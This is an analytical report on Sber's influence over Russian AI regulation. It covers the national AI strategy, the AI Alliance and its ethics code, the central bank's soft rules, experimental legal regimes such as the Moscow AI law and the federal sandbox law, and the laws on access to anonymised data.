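# Sber's positions on AI regulation and experimental legal regimes in Russia

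## Sber and the making of Russian AI rules

Sber is the state-controlled group around Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, and one of the country's main developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Its executives and lawyers have helped write Russian AI policy since 2019. They have argued that voluntary rules and supervised legal experiments should come before restrictive law, but they have also asked for new law, chiefly on access to data and liability for harm.

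### A bank that develops AI

In September 2020 Sberbank dropped the word "bank" from its logo. *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Petrella, Miller and Cooper, 2021) describes it as by then a leading technology firm as well as a bank, with Russia's biggest data centre, its own voice assistants and a taxi and home-delivery business. In November 2025 its chief executive, German Gref, said it was spending about $1 billion a year on AI, according to The Moscow Times' *Sberbank Using AI to Cut 20% of Staff by End of 2025* (2025).

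Sber uses much of this AI inside the bank. In March 2024, according to Cyprus Mail, AI made all of Sberbank's decisions on consumer credit, mortgages and car loans. It also made 40 per cent of the decisions on corporate loans, and Gref wanted to raise that to 80 per cent by the end of 2026. GigaChat, which Sber launched in 2023, is its family of large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to generate new text. It answers questions, holds conversations and creates images. Gref told Yuan (2024), in *Sber cuts out its own path in world of artificial intelligence*, that more than 4,000 companies were using it by May 2024.

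Gref, a former economy minister who has run the bank since 2007, puts Sber's case to the president and to parliament. Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of the management board, also chairs the supervisory board of the AI Alliance, an association of large Russian companies that develop or use AI. His statements may therefore express either Sber's view or the Alliance's. *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (2025), a law journal article by the lawyer Andrey Neznamov with Elvira Chache and Daria Churilova, surveys Russian AI rules. It is scholarship rather than a company statement, but all three give Sberbank as their affiliation.

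### Three kinds of rule

The debate in Russia is about what kind of rules should govern AI, and when. Russia has a voluntary code, the AI Code of Ethics, which the AI Alliance drew up with government support. It binds only the companies that sign it, and the law sets no penalty for breaking it.

An experimental legal regime, also called a regulatory sandbox, exempts registered participants from specific legal rules for a limited time so that they can test a technology. One such regime allows six companies to test driverless trucks for three years on several motorways, including the M-11 between Moscow and Saint Petersburg.

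A statute binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agree to it. Law No. 408-FZ of 31 July 2023, for example, requires owners of websites that recommend content to their users to disclose this and to publish an explanation of how the recommendations work.

Neznamov and colleagues call the Russian mixture "hybrid". They contrast it with the European Union's AI Act, a single law for AI in general, and they add technical standards to the mixture, of which the government planned 131. When they wrote, Russia still had no general AI law. The main steps towards one were these:

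- 10 October 2019: National AI Strategy
- 24 April 2020: Moscow AI law, which set up a sandbox in the capital
- 31 July 2020: federal sandbox law
- 2021: AI Code of Ethics
- 15 February 2024: revised National AI Strategy
- 8 July 2024: law on liability within sandboxes
- 8 August 2024: law on anonymised data
- 18 March 2026: draft law on state regulation of AI, from the Ministry of Digital Development
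- July 2026: the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passes the law on support for the development of AI technologies (the 2026 AI law)

### Who drafted the National AI Strategy

Writers on Russian AI often credit Sberbank with the country's 2019 AI strategy, and the evidence for this is good. In January 2019, President Vladimir Putin ordered the government to develop proposals for a strategy "with the participation of Sberbank of Russia and other interested organizations" (quoted in Bendett 2019, *Putin Orders Up a National AI Strategy*). That wording gave the bank a supporting role, but its role had grown by the autumn. *Sneak Preview* (Bendett 2019) reports that Putin told Sberbank in May to pull the ideas together, and that the bank then prepared the first draft, including an outline of how the state should regulate AI. Petrella and colleagues also name Sberbank as the drafter,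 and add that the internet companies Yandex and Mail.ru and the oil company Gazprom Neft reportedly contributed.

Sberbank prepared the draft on the president's orders and with help. It is unclear how much of the draft's wording remained in the decree that Putin signed on 10 October 2019.

The strategy was one of three documents that Sberbank was commissioned to write. The others were the AI "roadmap", an investment plan that the government approved in the same month, and the policy document for the AI federal project, which added targets and budgets to the strategy and was approved in August 2020. *Development of Artificial Intelligence*, an economy ministry notice translated by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), announced an AI subcommittee co-chaired by the minister and Gref.

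Petrella and colleagues attribute the government's choice of a bank for this work partly to Sberbank's reputation for having modernised itself through technology, but they think bureaucratic politics mattered too. The Kremlin distrusted Yandex, the obvious alternative. The researchers also suggest, as their own inference, that some officials may have wanted to keep AI investment away from the military and the security services.

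The February 2024 revision increased the number of regulatory areas from nine to 28. The new tasks included removing legal barriers to large language models, defining the limits of developers' responsibility, and giving developers more data through anonymisation, which means processing personal data so that it no longer identifies a person without additional information. All of this suits Sber, and it also suited the government, which had declared at a session under Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin in September 2023 that Russia should become a comfortable jurisdiction for developing safe AI. Neznamov and colleagues describe the revision at length but do not say who drafted it.

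### The AI Alliance

Gref announced the Alliance in November 2019, a month after the strategy. *Sberbank to create AI alliance, launches supercomputer* (bne IntelliNews, 2019) lists its founders as Sberbank, Yandex, Mail.ru, Gazprom Neft, the mobile operator MTS and a state fund, the Russian Direct Investment Fund. A year later, Petrella and colleagues found little visible cooperation among them except in lobbying. They credit the Alliance with a successful campaign for regulatory sandboxes but do not describe how the campaign went.

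The Alliance has since become something closer to an official adviser. In a list of instructions that appears to date from January 2023, Putin asked it to propose how Russian software developers should get access to depersonalised data, according to Interfax's *Putin orders that measures be drafted to support AI projects*. An industry association whose description fits the Alliance has also drafted a successor to the government's framework for AI regulation, which expired at the end of 2024. The Alliance's members would themselves be subject to the new framework, and Sber's first deputy chairman heads the Alliance's supervisory board.

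### From conference to instruction to statute

Sber also owns AI Journey, the conference that serves as the main annual occasion for bringing Russian AI policy before the president. Putin attends every year, according to Kommersant's *Путин выступил на пленарном заседании AI Journey в Москве* (2026). Some weeks afterwards, he approves a numbered, dated list of instructions to the government. Ministries and parliament then turn some of them into law. Neznamov and colleagues trace two 2024 statutes back through this process.

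| Presidential instruction | Occasion | What it asked for | Law that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pr-2242, 31 December 2020 | AI conference | Access to data for developers | No. 233-FZ, 8 August 2024 (anonymised data) |
| Pr-2371, 16 December 2021 | AI Journey, 12 November 2021 | Access to data; rules on who answers for harm in sandboxes; liability insurance | No. 233-FZ, and No. 169-FZ of 8 July 2024 (sandbox liability) |
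| Pr-172, 29 January 2023 | Not given | Access to data | No. 233-FZ |
| Pr-1770, 6 September 2023 | Government meeting | Division of liability for developing and using AI | No. 169-FZ |
| Number not given | AI Journey, 24 November 2023 | Liability for harm from testing and using AI | No. 169-FZ |

The latest completed round moved faster, but it produced a commission rather than a statute. Putin spoke at AI Journey on 19 November 2025 and signed instruction list Pr-22 on 3 January 2026. A presidential commission on AI followed in February, and the Kremlin's *Заседание Комиссии по вопросам развития технологий искусственного интеллекта* (2026) attributes its creation to the conference. Gref is a member. So are the defence minister, the director of the FSB (the domestic security service) and a former Yandex executive, according to Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his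 ex-bodyguard* (2026). Balakirev's *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года* (2026) reports that Putin proposed at the 2026 conference to update the national AI strategy again, this time to run to 2036.

This record is solid evidence that Sber has access to the president. Each year Sber chooses the setting in which he discusses AI, and his instructions to the government follow soon after. They came 34 days later in 2021 and 45 days later in the winter of 2025–26. The record also shows that the instructions came before the laws, by several months to more than three and a half years.

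It is much weaker evidence that Sber wrote the laws. Neznamov and colleagues list what the president ordered, not what Sber had asked for. They also work backwards from existing statutes, so they leave out instructions that never led to a law. The issue of liability reached the president through an ordinary government meeting as well as through AI Journey. Putin gave the order on data three times before parliament acted, and Neznamov and colleagues mention "long discussions". The resulting law lets the Ministry of Digital Development require holders of personal data to anonymise it and upload it to a state system. Sber, a bank with a very large store of customer data, is unlikely to have chosen that requirement.

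Vedyakhin comes closest to claiming authorship. In July 2026 he told a Chinese publication that the Alliance had played "an important role" in drafting the AI bill by presenting a joint position for business. He added that the heads of its member companies sit on the president's AI task force and lead key working groups there. The AI Alliance (2026), reporting the interview on its own website, strengthened this to "a key role". Neither version mentions a specific clause that the Alliance wrote or changed, and the claim concerns the Alliance, not Sber alone. The task force may be the presidential commission, which first met on 15 May 2026, eight weeks after the ministry had published its March draft. If so, seats on it could help members change the bill but can hardly explain the first text.

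### What Sber stands to gain or lose

Sber comes to these discussions with several interests, and they do not all point the same way.

As an AI developer, Sber wants data to train its models and clarity about how far it is responsible for what they do. It also gains from any policy that favours Russian models over foreign ones. On 17 July 2026 Gref told the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, that dependence on foreign models was dangerous because other countries could cut off access, and that Russia had to build its own models and computing infrastructure. The Federation Council's *Г. Греф рассказал о глобальных вызовах и возможностях России* records the warning and the reply from the chamber's speaker, Valentina Matviyenko, who called Gref the main driver of AI in the country. The warning may well be right, but it is also an argument for buying Sber's products.

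As a lender, Sber makes many automated decisions about people. A law that entitled every refused borrower to an explanation or a human review would affect its entire retail loan business. Such a law could also affect Sber as an employer. In November 2025, Gref announced that the bank would lay off a fifth of its staff after AI systems had identified "inefficient" workers.

Sber has conflicting interests in data regulation. Sberbank has more than 3 million corporate clients besides its retail customers, and its technology subsidiary has built a "data factory" that earns money by analysing client behaviour. Looser rules on anonymised data would let Sber do more with its own data and give it access to records held by others, including the state. A duty to share data would give its competitors some of the same advantage. Sber can therefore favour access to data in general but object to a particular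 scheme for providing it.

State control complicates Sber's role in making AI rules, because its owner is also its regulator. A commentator in The Moscow Times (2019) inferred that the bank and the Kremlin had converging interests, since Sberbank wanted to get more out of its clients and the Kremlin wanted to learn more about voters. Petrella and colleagues make a more modest case. They argue that leading the national effort allowed Gref to appear as a "good corporate citizen" while making investments that the bank would probably have made anyway. The February 2020 version of the AI roadmap foresaw total spending of 244 billion roubles ($3.83 billion), and Sberbank offered to contribute 112 billion. Almost 55 billion of that was for AI in its own business, but it still counted as national investment.

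## Self-regulation or binding law

In public, Sber's executives defend light rules as good for Russian technology rather than for Sber. They argue that AI changes faster than parliament can rewrite a statute, so restrictions written too early slow domestic developers down. In the meantime, they say, codes of conduct and technical standards can keep the technology in check because these are quick to revise.

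### The argument and who makes it

Vedyakhin told Reuters on 12 December 2024 that the EU and China were putting too many obstacles in the way of AI developers and that Russia would take a different approach, according to Brussels Signal's *EU overregulation gives edge to Russian AI, Moscow bank boss says* (2024).

The other two steps are closer to the work of Sber's lawyers. Neznamov and colleagues say that governments around the world are growing wary of a single law for all AI and prefer "flexible and adaptive solutions". They approve of Russia's hybrid approach.

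Some scholars outside Sber agree. Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko (2025), in *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model*, argue that no single framework law could now cover the many different AI technologies, and that imposing one would hold them back. They would prefer parliament to legislate in small steps, correcting its laws as it goes. Yulia Kharitonova, a law professor at Moscow State University, also argues in *Принципы разработки технологий искусственного интеллекта и их правовое закрепление в России и за рубежом* that it is too early to write principles for AI into statute.

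Sber's emphasis has shifted. When its board adopted ethical principles for AI, before October 2021, Gref stressed that "we are not imposing them on anyone outside our group". By that October the AI Alliance had a code ready for the whole industry. Vedyakhin argued that ethics mattered commercially because large corporations that got it wrong had lost share value and customers (Kommersant, 2021). In 2024 he compared Russia favourably with the EU, and by July 2026 he was crediting the Alliance with helping to draft a statute.

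Gref sounded more uneasy in his latest remarks, on 23 October 2026, when he called the pace of AI development probably one of the biggest challenges of the day. He recalled that about two years earlier he had not known where the limit lay or what would be left for people to do. Prime's *Греф назвал темпы развития ИИ одним из самых больших "вызовов"* (2026) records no call for legislation. Sber gives the pace of AI development as its reason for legislating slowly, though it could equally be a reason to legislate quickly.

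### The laws Sber does want

The "hybrid" that Neznamov and colleagues favour includes statutes, so "self-regulation instead of law" is an unfair summary of their position. Some of the statutes they describe impose real duties. Makers of medical AI software must register it with the health regulator, and companies in a sandbox must insure themselves against liability for harm to life, health or property.

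Still, most of the legislation they look forward to would help developers. They warn that Russia will not get a comprehensive system "unless legal barriers are systematically identified and addressed". The government framework they want renewed had four main headings: removing administrative barriers, bringing AI into ordinary civil transactions, improving the circulation of data, and sandboxes. None of these is mainly about people affected by AI decisions, although the government did include individual rights among the framework's aims. Sber's position is better described as support for enabling law and voluntary restraint now, with restrictive law introduced later, sector by sector.

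### How the voluntary system works

Sber's own AI ethics principles apply to every company in the group and call for AI that is secure, explainable, reliable, responsible and fair. The detailed commitments are looser. Systems are to be controllable "as much as possible", and Sber "strives" for transparency. A working group under Sber's committee on environmental, social and governance matters handles disputed cases and monitors how well the principles are being adopted. On internal request, it also works with the group's risk committee to study the risks of a particular use. EWDN's *Sber adopts artificial intelligence ethics principles* mentions no outside auditor, customer complaint process or penalty.

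The AI Code of Ethics extends the same idea to other organisations. To sign, a company, university or public body applies to a commission, which keeps a public register of signatories. The AI Alliance runs the commission's secretariat. Each new signatory should name an ethics officer, if possible within two months. The Code covers only civilian AI, and only matters that the law does not yet regulate. All its provisions are formally recommendations, but *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2021), the text of the Code, words some more firmly than others.

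| Signatories "must" | Signatories are advised to |
|---|---|
| obey Russian law, including the law on personal data | assess the risks that their systems pose to people's rights and freedoms |
| take steps to ensure that their algorithms and data do not cause intentional discrimination | tell users that they are dealing with AI where rights or critical areas of life are at stake |
| prevent the use of AI for the purpose of causing harm | let users end such contact if they wish |
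| keep moral choices, and responsibility for the results, with people or companies | give users reliable information about a system's limits and possible harms |

Much of the left-hand column repeats existing legal requirements. The right-hand column lists what someone refused a loan would need to find out that an AI system was involved and to avoid dealing with it. Signatories should also make it possible for a person to cancel an important decision by an AI system, but only "where reasonably applicable".

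The discrimination clause is also narrow. It covers only intentional discrimination, and it exempts rules for different groups of users if the company has openly declared them. Companies may define these groups by social and economic status, among other characteristics, so a lender that published its rules for sorting customers by wealth would not be breaking the Code.

The Code provides for no fine or expulsion if a signatory breaks it. Signatories may compile a public collection of the best and worst practices, which could embarrass an offender, and the authorities may consider adherence when granting state support. People who come across an unethical use of AI can report it through a form on the Code's official website, *AI Ethics Code*. The commission promises to review the report and reply, but not to reverse a decision or compensate anyone.

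Neznamov, the Sberbank lawyer who co-wrote the 2025 article and heads the bank's Center for Human-Centric AI, chairs the commission. He also belongs to the six-member working group that sets the compliance criteria and assesses signatories against them. An analyst from another organisation leads that group, and its other members come from a technical university, a software company, an internet institute and the Skolkovo technology foundation. Sber therefore does not control the process, but one of its managers helps assess whether Sber complies.

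The Code had 25 signatories in November 2021 and now has 1,294, of which 423 joined at a single technology congress. Andzhey Arshavsky, a data analysis director at Gazprom Neft, told Kommersant in 2021 that signing was an advertising campaign "in a good sense", and that compulsion would kill everything good in the initiative. The number of signatories is good evidence that companies like to be associated with the Code, but it is almost no help in judging how they behave.

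### The central bank and other lenders

The Bank of Russia, the central bank, which supervises lenders, supports Sber's preference for soft rules. In July 2025 it sent financial institutions an advisory code built on five principles: human-centricity, fairness, transparency, security and responsible risk management. Under the code, institutions should tell clients when they are dealing with AI, let them refuse to deal with it, and regularly check the quality of their systems. Stanislav Korop, then acting head of the bank's financial technology department, called soft regulation "the most appropriate option for the Russian market at the current stage", according to the Bank of Russia's *Five principles for using AI* (2025).

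Companies can ignore a promise among themselves more easily than advice from their supervisor. In a consultation paper that November, *Применение искусственного интеллекта на финансовом рынке* (2025), the central bank said it would monitor whether institutions follow the code. It published the results of the consultation on 28 May 2026 and confirmed soft regulation as one of two main lines of development, alongside platforms for sharing data. The Bank of Russia's *AI in finance* (2026) also states that the market already follows the code, but gives no figures. The comments it reports came from market participants, who had an interest in keeping regulation soft.

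Three days earlier, with the ministry's March 2026 draft on the table, leading bankers had spoken against heavy regulation at a congress of the Association of Banks of Russia. They agreed on less than the headline of Interfax's *CBR, banks see excessive regulation as main risk for AI development* (2026) suggests:

- Elvira Nabiullina, governor of the central bank, called overregulation the main risk and said that detailed restrictions would bring everything to a standstill. But she did want general concepts in law and support for Russian models.
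- Andrei Kostin, head of the state bank VTB, wanted "maximally liberal legislation", because Russia lagged far behind the United States and China.
- Vladimir Verkhoshinsky, head of the private Alfa-Bank, saw no need to regulate at this stage and thought it professionally impossible.

Nabiullina's position is the closest of the three to that of Sber's lawyers. Verkhoshinsky wants no law for now, which is not Sber's position.

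### The case for binding law

Legislators who want a statute have generally welcomed the voluntary codes. In April 2024 Alexander Khinshtein, then chairman of the State Duma's information policy committee, called the declarations that business had accepted "very good" but thought them insufficient. He complained in Interfax's *AI law necessary in Russia* (2024) that AI appeared in only two Russian laws, and only in passing. He wanted a separate law that would set boundaries without stopping technical progress. In October 2026, with a general law already in force, another committee chairman, Pavel Krasheninnikov, still called the legal framework for AI a priority. NIA-Federatsiya's *Этико-правовые рамки для искусственного интеллекта* (2026) welcomed this on the ground that generative AI brings many risks and people need legal protection before harm occurs.

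A more ambitious attempt came in February 2025, when public discussion began on a draft law "On Regulating AI Systems in Russia". It was intended as a single comprehensive framework for developing and using AI, and a working group on the bill met at the State Duma. This appears to be the draft that Buryaga and colleagues describe as risk-oriented, with duties that increase with the danger a system poses. Supporters of a risk-based law say it avoids overregulation because a music recommender need not carry the same burdens as a system that decides on loans.

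The legal objection to relying on codes is that companies cannot settle among themselves who owes what to an injured outsider. Tereschenko and Tokolov (2025), in *Model Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and other Advanced Technologies*, accept that a code can state a position on liability, and they credit the Russian Code for its position that a person or company must always answer for what AI does. But only public authorities can decide whether that is the developer, the owner or the operator. They add that nearly all the Code's priorities are already in the constitution or federal law. Both authors work at institutions attached to the Russian government, so they are independent of Sber but not of the state.

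The lack of a remedy matters more as automated decisions spread. By March 2024 AI was making all of Sberbank's consumer credit decisions. In November 2023 Gref had said that the ultimate goal was to issue every loan without human intervention, according to Interfax's *Sberbank wants to boost share of lending based on AI decisions*. The Code leaves existing law in place, so customers can still go to court, but it gives them no new claim. A customer who never learns how the bank made a decision will struggle to show that it was wrong.

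Stricter proposals have circulated since the Code began. In July 2021 a Council of Europe committee published a survey of 260 experts from government, business and research in different countries. Most wanted tighter state regulation and thought existing recommendations were too weak to solve practical problems. They favoured requiring organisations that deploy an algorithm to prove it is safe, and giving people the right to have a human review its decisions. Kommersant reported these findings in the same supplement that presented the Code. A director at the software company ABBYY, one of the three Russian firms that already had their own AI principles, also wanted binding ethical requirements in sensitive fields such as medicine.

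### Where the two sides part

The two sides' stated positions are close. Tereschenko and Tokolov think the best option is to combine regulation with self-regulation, since tough restrictions would hold AI back and weak rules would endanger people's rights. Neznamov and his co-authors could agree with that. The two sides would disagree about which duties can safely remain voluntary while the technology is young, particularly the duties to tell people about AI, let a human review its decisions and pay for harm.

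The choice between self-regulation and binding law depends largely on whether early legislation slows developers, and Sber's side has offered little evidence that it does. When Vedyakhin criticised the EU in December 2024, he was predicting the effects of its AI Act, whose first provisions did not apply until 2 February 2025. His example of China is weak, because Kostin, who shares his dislike of restrictions, places China far ahead of Russia. China has other advantages, so this does not prove that regulation is harmless. But Russia fell behind while it had no general AI law, so such a law cannot explain the gap.

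A survey that Neznamov and colleagues cite is also awkward for Sber. The government's National AI Development Center and the All-Russia Public Opinion Research Center found that the share of AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35 per cent in 2021 to 22 per cent in 2023. The article gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the question. The survey's title refers to people "interested in AI development", who may not all be developers, and the footnote for the 2021 wave links to a 2024 index of how ready industries are for AI. Without the wording, it is hard to know whether developers became happier with the rules or ran into worse problems.

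If the figures are sound, defenders of the voluntary approach can argue that it was working, while opponents can argue that regulation was a minor complaint, so there was room for more of it. The figures don't show how developers would respond to a strict law, because Russia did not have one in 2021 or 2023.

Sber's argument that codes adapt quickly is stronger. By spring 2025 the Code had two companion declarations, one on generative AI and one on exports, and guidelines for general-purpose robots. Russia also has a voluntary certification system, Intellimetrics, which tests AI against national standards. A parliament would have struggled to act as quickly. But quick revision is useful only if companies follow the revised text, and nobody can force them to.

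The government's test for making the Code binding has the same weakness. Dmitry Chernyshenko, then the deputy prime minister speaking for the government on AI, told Kommersant in 2021 that ethics supplements law and standards and cannot replace them. But he ruled out making the Code binding, at least until officials saw direct risks of its being broken. Under the Code, a commission of signatories and their allies is largely responsible for finding breaches, and if it misses them, a law will continue to seem unnecessary.

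By 2026 the government had come to see legislation as a way to help AI developers. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko argued in July that Russia needed legal rules to support its own AI companies, according to Kashevarova's *Григоренко рассказал, зачем нужно нормативно-правовое регулирование в сфере ИИ* (2026). He said in Mironov's *Григоренко сообщил детали нового закона "О поддержке развития технологий ИИ"* (2026) that the law that followed contains no bans. But in November an expert interviewed for BFM.ru's *Эксперт о новых правилах развития ИИ в РФ* (2026) warned that bureaucracy from a new ministry document could slow Russian models down.

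Calls for stronger protection have continued. Bobrov's *Закон для нейросети* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a group of experts published a draft law on the safe use of AI. It included extra duties for makers and operators, protection for users and rules on who is responsible for errors. The government is in no hurry to adopt such a law. In Petrov's *Григоренко: не идет речи о втором пакете мер нового закона об ИИ* (2026), Grigorenko said that no second package of measures was under discussion and that Russia would spend several years gradually applying its existing framework.

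## Experimental legal regimes and access to data

In Russia, sandboxes are a middle option between a voluntary code and a binding statute. The authorities measure the effects of exempting participants from a rule, then decide whether to change it for everyone.

Sber's lawyers share this reasoning with the people who wrote the sandbox laws. Neznamov and colleagues credit the sandboxes with making road tests of driverless vehicles possible. Buryaga and colleagues argue more fully that an exemption removes the risk that a company testing something new will break a rule written for older technology, and that it lets the authorities find out how the technology behaves before they write permanent rules. They quote two other Russian scholars, who say that nobody can design regulation for "things whose operating principles are not fully understood".

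### Sber's part in the Moscow experiment

Three accounts from August 2019 describe a plan for an AI experiment in Moscow, but they differ slightly on Sberbank's role. Citing the newspaper Kommersant, Gaaze (2019) writes in *How the Kremlin Set Its Sights on Artificial Intelligence* that Sberbank planned to create the experiment's platform. The Russian software association RUSSOFT reports in *Moscow city aims to launch experimental platform for AI technologies* (2019) that the bank was discussing the platform with the city and federal authorities. RUSSOFT's *Moscow might emerge as Russia’s “hothouse” for AI* (2019), which also relies on Kommersant, reports that the authorities were bringing the bank into the discussions.

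None of the three sources quotes anyone from Sberbank. They show that the bank took part in the talks and that the planners wanted Gref on a coordination council, where he would have sat with Moscow's mayor, a deputy prime minister and two senior Kremlin officials.

The plan would have given participants lighter rules, tax privileges and access to the city's data. According to Gaaze, the data included anonymised records of payments, parking tickets, fines and health screenings. The proposed uses ranged from medical diagnostics to face recognition for security. The planners had not yet worked out how to make this access legal.

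Such a platform would plainly have suited Sber, but this does not show that Sber devised it. Two members of the State Duma, Alexander Zhukov and Irina Belykh, sponsored the bill that followed, according to Interfax's *Moscow may serve as AI testing ground* (2020). The law firm Gowling WLG's *Moscou : nouveau cadre juridique expérimental pour les entreprises d’IA en démarrage* describes the bill as popular with Russia's IT community. Together with the AI Alliance's campaign for sandboxes, this is good evidence that the industry wanted the law, but it is not a statement by Sber and does not show that Sber later joined the experiment.

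### How the Moscow AI law worked

The Moscow AI law ran for five years from 1 July 2020. It gave Russia its first statutory definition of AI, as technology that imitates human cognitive functions and produces results at least comparable with those of human intellectual work. Clifford Chance's *Russia's New Law Encourages Implementation of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies in Moscow* (2020) quotes the definition, which also covers self-learning and making decisions without a preset algorithm.

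Only companies and sole traders registered in Moscow could join. They had to develop, introduce or sell AI technology, or goods and services based on it. Sole traders and company directors could not have an outstanding conviction for an economic crime, or for any crime of medium gravity or worse. Applicants who met these conditions became participants when they were added to a special register.

The law left most of the detail to the city government. AEB's *Experimental AI regime to be introduced in Moscow*, a briefing by lawyers at the firm CMS, lists its powers:

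- to set the conditions and procedure for developing and introducing AI
- to decide when and how participants could use the results
- to decide when owners of city cameras could hand over images, and how
- to write the rules for processing personal data, with the communications ministry's approval

Maxim Ali, a partner at a Russian law firm, therefore called the experimental AI law a framework law in Maxima Legal's *Maxim Ali has commented on an experimental law for artificial intelligence*. Neznamov and colleagues add the more ambitious aim of making technologies with a proven benefit compulsory in Moscow and then spreading them elsewhere.

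The clearest change to existing law concerned personal data, which Russian law normally allows to be processed only on a legal basis such as consent. The Moscow AI law added a clause to Article 6 of the law on personal data that allowed participants to process anonymised data without consent. They could do so only to make state or municipal administration more efficient, or for another purpose named in the Moscow AI law. An amendment to Article 10 did the same for anonymised health data. Participants could not pass the data to anyone outside the experiment or store it outside Moscow.

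Lawyers at Gowling WLG found the storage rule unclear, given how widely companies use cloud services. In *A new experimental legal framework in Russia shows the perils and promise*, they also objected that the law did not explain how participants would erase the data and protect privacy, or who would be responsible for failed anonymisation. A bill in the Duma proposed postponing the law until July 2025, the month the experiment was due to end, so that parliament could fill such gaps. The bill drew criticism at its first reading, and the experiment went ahead.

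A coordination council was supposed to monitor the experiment and then advise the federal government on whether to change Russian law. Lidings' *Starting from 1 July 2020 an experiment will be conducted in Moscow* describes this advice as the basis for any amendments. The city approved the council's regulations by decree on 3 December 2020, five months after the experiment began. *Experimental Legal Regime in Order to Create the Necessary Conditions*, a review of the law's first four years, cites the decree.

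The experiment's original term expired on 1 July 2025. Under the bill as introduced, the city's rules for the experiment would then lapse. It is unclear whether the authorities extended it or what the council recommended.

Parliament had not waited for that advice. The Duma passed the federal sandbox law on 22 July 2020, three weeks after the Moscow experiment began. In August 2024, almost 11 months before the experiment was due to end, a new statute changed the general rules on anonymised data. Lawmakers may have learned something from the experiment while it ran, but they did not follow the sequence of testing, measuring and then legislating.

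### The federal sandbox law

Salikhov (2020), in *“Regulatory Sandboxes” in Russia*, distinguishes the Moscow method, a special statute for a single experiment, from a general procedure that many applicants can use. The federal sandbox law created such a procedure. It covers eight fields, including medicine, transport, finance and public services, and the government may add others. As amended in July 2021, it works as follows:

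1. A company, sole trader or public body sends a proposal to the responsible federal body, with a draft programme of special rules and an assessment of the risks. Foreign companies cannot apply. Nor can Russian companies in which offshore entities hold half or more of the capital.
2. The federal body has 15 working days to check the application. It then consults the regulator for the field, an organisation representing business and, for an experiment in a single region, the regional government. They have 25 working days to reply.
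3. The federal body has 15 working days to form its own view. If it, the regulator and the region all consider the experiment impossible, it refuses the application. If they disagree, a coordinating body tries to settle the matter.
4. The government considers the proposal within 30 working days and approves the programme by decree. For experiments in finance, the Bank of Russia takes the decision.

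An unopposed application could therefore get through these stages in about four months. The regime may last up to three years, and the government may extend it by one year.

A sandbox programme can set aside part of a federal statute only if that statute expressly allows it. Parliament therefore had to pass a companion law, No. 331-FZ of 2 July 2021, before many experiments could begin. It made possible experiments with driverless taxis, heavy cargo drones, telemedicine and the analysis of health and economic data. For example, it let programmes adjust definitions in the road safety law, and it exempted AI-assisted health care inside a sandbox from certain requirements for an ethics committee and an expert council.

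A programme may not restrict constitutional rights or grant tax breaks, so the federal law would not allow the tax privileges in the 2019 plan for Moscow. A programme also may not cover activities with a high risk of damage to vital interests, such as protecting state secrets or securing critical information infrastructure.

Participants must tell prospective customers how the special rules differ from the ordinary ones. Customers who then go ahead have legally consented to the special rules. Other people the experiment may affect get less protection. Participants must notify them, for instance with signs at the entrance to the test area, but a pedestrian can't practically refuse to share a street with a driverless car.

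An innovation qualifies for a sandbox only if existing rules make it impossible or much harder, which limits how far sandboxes can support Sber's case for delaying restrictive law. Driverless vehicles qualify easily because traffic law was written for vehicles with drivers. Automated lending is different, since Sberbank already uses AI for its consumer credit decisions. A sandbox programme can impose new duties on participants, but a lender that needs no exemption has little reason to volunteer for them. Sandboxes are therefore much better at showing whether to relax an old rule than whether people refused a loan need a new one.

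### Testing a driverless car

The government approved one regime, for Yandex Tests, on 9 March 2022. Its conditions vary by place. In parts of Moscow, in the technology town of Innopolis and in the Sirius federal territory, a test driver must sit in the driver's or front passenger seat. At the Skolkovo Innovation Center and in Innopolis, the car may also travel unattended while a human operator sets the route and supervises remotely.

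Each participant must report its results at least 70 working days before such a regime ends. The federal body combines the reports into an assessment, using the programme's indicators, and holds a public discussion. It then agrees with the regulator and the business organisation on one of three findings: the special rules can become general law, can do so with changes, or cannot. If the finding is favourable, the government either starts to amend the law or extends the regime for another year.

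The government approved the regime for driverless trucks on the M-11 and other motorways in October 2022. The truck maker KAMAZ takes part alongside Avtotekh, StarLine, Globaltruck Logistic and the logistics arms of the retailers Magnit and X5, and the state company Avtodor operates the infrastructure. Neznamov and colleagues do not identify any of these firms as belonging to Sber, so their list neither confirms that Sber takes part nor rules out a connection through ownership.

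Moscow's metro company also runs a driverless tram under an experimental regime for driverless transport. Tests began in May 2024 and regular passenger trips in September 2025. Moscow Metro's *Беспилотный трамвай* (2025) reports that the tram has covered more than 15,000 kilometres and broke no traffic rules during its checks, though these are the operator's own results.

General law has moved more slowly. In 2025, more than three years after the government approved the Yandex regime, Neznamov and colleagues wrote that a federal law on highly automated vehicles was still being drafted.

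### From permission to share data to a duty to share it

The laws on anonymised data first gave sandbox participants a privilege, and by 2024 they could also impose a duty on anyone who holds personal data.

| Law | What it permits or requires | Where the data may go |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow AI law, April 2020 | Participants may process anonymised data without consent | Only to other participants, with storage in Moscow |
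| No. 331-FZ, July 2021 | Participants in federal sandboxes may do so if their programme allows it | To nobody else; participants must destroy the data when they leave |
| No. 233-FZ, August 2024 | The Ministry of Digital Development may require holders to anonymise and upload data | Into a state system, where approved users may process it |

The sandbox rules let participants hold the data themselves, under conditions. Under the 2024 law (No. 233-FZ), by contrast, the ministry groups the uploaded data into datasets, and users can work on them only through the state system rather than taking a copy.

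This restriction could make the data considerably less valuable to a developer of large language models. Training such models takes a great deal of computing power, so the data's value would depend largely on the state platform's computing capacity.

The same law added rules on regional datasets to the Moscow AI law. Olifirenko (2025), in *Legal Regulation of the Processing and Use of Faces and Voices*, explains that these datasets may include images of people's faces and recordings of their voices without their prior consent. The authorities must notify these people, who can object. State and municipal bodies and organisations under their control supply the data, which pass through a regional system to the federal platform. Officials may group the data there by characteristics such as age, sex or place of residence. Olifirenko describes this as a system still under construction in 2025.

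Sber has interests both as an AI developer and as a holder of data, and its lawyers speak mainly for the developer. Neznamov and colleagues write that "data is essential for AI progress" and present anonymisation as a key means of getting it to developers. They describe the ministry's new power to demand data in detail but neither welcome it nor object to it, and they do not say which side Sber took in the discussions that preceded the law.

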